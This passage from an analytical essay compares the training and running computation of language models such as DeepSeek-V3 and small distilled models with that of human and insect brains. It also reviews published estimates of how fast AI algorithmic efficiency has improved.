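The companies that build the strongest AI systems of 2026 do not publish the systems' sizes. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) estimates them from how accurately the systems answer questions about obscure facts. Li tested 93 models of known size on questions such as when minor museums were founded, and found that the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. The largest of these models had 1.6 trillion parameters. By this measure, several models of undisclosed size are plausibly larger,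 but each estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of three.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, did publish figures for DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. The model was no longer among the strongest by 2026, but its published figures make a full comparison possible. Its two computation figures are calculated from its size, at about six FLOP per active parameter for each token in training and two for each token in use.

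| Quantity | Human | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses | 671 billion parameters, 37 billion active for any one token |
| Experience | 10⁹ seconds | 14.8 trillion tokens |
| Computation for learning | about 10²⁴ FLOP | about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Computation in use | about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | about 7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token |

There is no sign of a shortcut in the training figures. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about as much computation as a human brain does in three lifetimes, and Epoch has estimated about 500 lifetimes for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. These systems also need far more text than people do. By the count that put GPT-3's training text at 100 lifetimes of reading, DeepSeek-V3's was about 5,000 lifetimes. But people also learn from what they see, and including that changes the comparison when the data is measured in bits. At 17 bits a token, DeepSeek-V3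 received about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ bits, a quarter of what Cannell thinks a person takes in after compression.

Running the model takes much less computation. A person speaks at about three tokens a second. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would use about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, several thousand times less than the usual figure for the brain. This is the best sign so far that some of what people do with language needs far less computation than a brain performs. The comparison is imperfect because the brain also sees, moves and keeps the body alive while it talks. Newer systems also often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. At 100 tokens a second, DeepSeek-V3 would be close to the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain, and a larger model could easily be inside it.

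Hinton's point about facts depends on how much people know. According to research Li cites, a language model can store two to four bits per parameter. If Byrnes is right that an adult has learned at most 100 billion bits, a model could hold all of it in 25 to 50 billion parameters, and a brain has thousands of times as many synapses. But if people retain anything close to 10¹⁵ bits from a lifetime of seeing and moving, which is how much Cannell thinks synapses can store, even the largest models hold only a small fraction of that.

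By 2026 the strongest systems could write software, prove new theorems and answer specialist questions in most academic fields. Animals' main remaining advantage is that they need little practice to handle the physical world. In 2021 Nathaniel Hunt and colleagues reported that wild squirrels adjusted their leaps to unfamiliar, bendy branches within a few attempts. A robot hand that OpenAI trained to turn a Rubik's cube in 2019 had practised for about 13,000 simulated years. Robots have become much better since, but their developers still rely heavily on simulated practice. Animals also keep learning all their lives, while most language models' weights stay fixed after training. Von Hünerbein and colleagues note that artificial networks use several orders of magnitude more energy than brains, though much of that goes to moving data between memory and processor.

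### Small language models

A language model with a few billion parameters is the closest thing anyone has built to a small, intelligent brain. A honeybee has about a billion synapses, so such a model has about as many adjustable connections as a few honeybees.

Some of these models are good at narrow kinds of reasoning. In January 2025 DeepSeek released one with 1.5 billion parameters that solved 29 per cent of the problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest that gives strong school students an average of 12 minutes per problem. GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model from OpenAI, solved 9 per cent. If the small model wrote 10,000 tokens for each problem, it used about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per problem, about as many as a brain performs in a thirtieth of a second.

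The problems had been online for months, so the model may have seen some of them in training. It also did much worse outside mathematics. On difficult science questions with four possible answers, it scored 34 per cent, not far above chance, while GPT-4o scored 50.

Li thinks small models differ like this because reasoning, unlike factual knowledge, can be compressed. Better training lets a network of a given size reason better, but the network can't work out a museum's opening date from general principles, so it has to store the date. He tested this on 100 open models with known release dates. If knowledge of obscure facts had improved like other abilities, scores at a fixed size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. They rose by 0.13 points a month, which could be due to chance.

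Li takes his benchmark for improvement from *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), which found that ability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. He also says that a 7-billion-parameter model of 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter one of 2023 on standard tests. The two claims are hard to reconcile, because doubling every 3.5 months for three years would be an improvement of more than a thousandfold, not tenfold. The tenfold figure is safer. *Densing Law of LLMs* itself warns that nobody can yet measure a model's absolute ability accurately, and small models can improve on a well-known test without improving as much elsewhere.

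The small models' performance is impressive, but they have help that no animal gets. DeepSeek made its small models by distillation, training them on solutions written by a much larger model, R1. All language models also learn from human text, which records what billions of large brains worked out.

DeepSeek trained one 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding correct answers to practice problems, and another of the same size on solutions from a teacher model, R1. On the same mathematics contest, the first scored 47 per cent and the second 73 per cent. So a network of that size could hold considerably more skill than the first model gained on its own with that method and amount of practice.

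The objection is therefore stronger for the computation needed to learn a skill than for the computation needed to use it. A distilled model still has to produce each answer with its own parameters. If a small model could do everything a person can, it would show that human-level thought needs little computation per second, even if a giant model had taught it. But the computation used to find the skill would include the teacher's and, in some sense, that of the people who wrote the training text. A bee has nobody to learn algebra from, so capable small models are not evidence that a bee with a better algorithm could have become clever by itself.

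Even small models take a lot of computation to train. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. This took roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 70 per cent of the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime. A bee that lives for six weeks performs only about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, if each of its synapses passes on one signal a second and each signal counts as one FLOP. Even if that estimate is a hundred times too low, training the model took over a million times as much computation as the bee performs in its life. Bees may therefore lack human-like abilities partly because they die before they could learn them. This weakens the small-brain argument against algorithms that need little computation to run but a lot to train, though not against algorithms that also save computation in learning.

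### How quickly the algorithms improve

Several groups have tried to measure how fast AI developers reduce the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. A shortcut to intelligence would require the same kind of reduction. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes three estimates, in which the computation needed halves every six to eight months.

More recent estimates are higher and less certain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. They used three families of Llama models to measure how much extra computation improves ability when the training method stays the same, and attributed the rest of the improvement over time to better methods. Their central estimate is that the computation needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, but estimates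 range from no improvement to fiftyfold, depending mostly on which Llama family they used. They left out distilled models because a student model's training computation doesn't include the computation used to train its teacher.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the model that reached each level of ability with the least training computation between 2023 and 2025. The computation required fell by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how the author combined the levels. The author expects it to fall by a factor of about 20 over the next year but would not be surprised by anything from 2 to 200. These estimates would be too high if developers are increasingly training models for the tests, which they may be. Newer models also tend to reason for longer before answering, so each use takes more computation, which offsets some of the saving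 in training.

Even the low estimates are very fast by evolution's standards. At sixfold a year, efficiency rises about 1,300-fold in four years. But these figures compare new AI methods with old ones, not with the brain, so some of the gain may only have brought machines closer to the brain's efficiency.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gains could come from better data rather than better algorithms, and gains from better data are not shortcuts.

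### Gains that depend on scale

Large and small systems can improve at very different rates, which an average does not show. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model, removed its improvements one by one, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same accuracy in predicting text. Most of the improvements had reduced the computation less than twofold. The individual gains multiplied to about 22-fold, but the improvements combined reduced computation only about 8-fold because their effects overlap. With published estimates for untested changes included, the total was still below 100-fold.

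Most of the missing gain appeared when the researchers varied the scale. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the previous standard. The transformer needed about 8 times less computation at the lowest level of accuracy they compared, and about 29 times less at a higher level. They extended the trend to the amount of computation developers used in 2023 and estimated that the change of design gave a 350-fold gain. Including a better balance between model size and data, and smaller improvements, the total gain was 3,360-fold. Gains that grow with scale made up 88 per cent of this total, counted in orders of magnitude.

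The large figures are extrapolations. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 level of computation, 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, far exceeds what the researchers tested. A small error in the trend could greatly change the total, and the LSTM might have done better at large scale with more careful tuning. The study also does not cover the reasoning models of 2024 and later. In an earlier analysis, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues attributed about 20 per cent of the gains to the transformer, compared with 72 per cent in this study, but they did not have enough data to test whether the rate of progress depends on scale.

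If the pattern is right, progress in small systems has been much slower. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic improvements from 2012 to 2023 raised efficiency only about twentyfold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is close to the rough figure for a honeybee's lifetime of learning. At 2023 compute levels, which correspond to about five months of human brain activity, the same improvements raised efficiency by a factor of thousands. Chess shows a similar pattern in running programs rather than training them, since Stockfish's advantage over older programs shrinks on very slow machines.

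A twentyfold gain would still be valuable to a bee, so this doesn't explain why insects lack every good algorithm. It matters more for algorithms that help only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods make small models worse and large ones better. Researchers who tested new ideas only on small models could miss these methods, but unlike natural selection, they can deliberately build a large model to check.

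Such an algorithm could still be a shortcut at the human level. Suppose one cut the computation for a human lifetime of learning a thousandfold, by making both the network and the amount of experience it needs about 32 times smaller. The result would be a mind with about 2.7 billion neurons that learned in one year what a person learns in 32. A macaw has slightly more neurons than that, so parrots and monkeys could have provided evidence of this algorithm, but only if it already helped in brains of their size.
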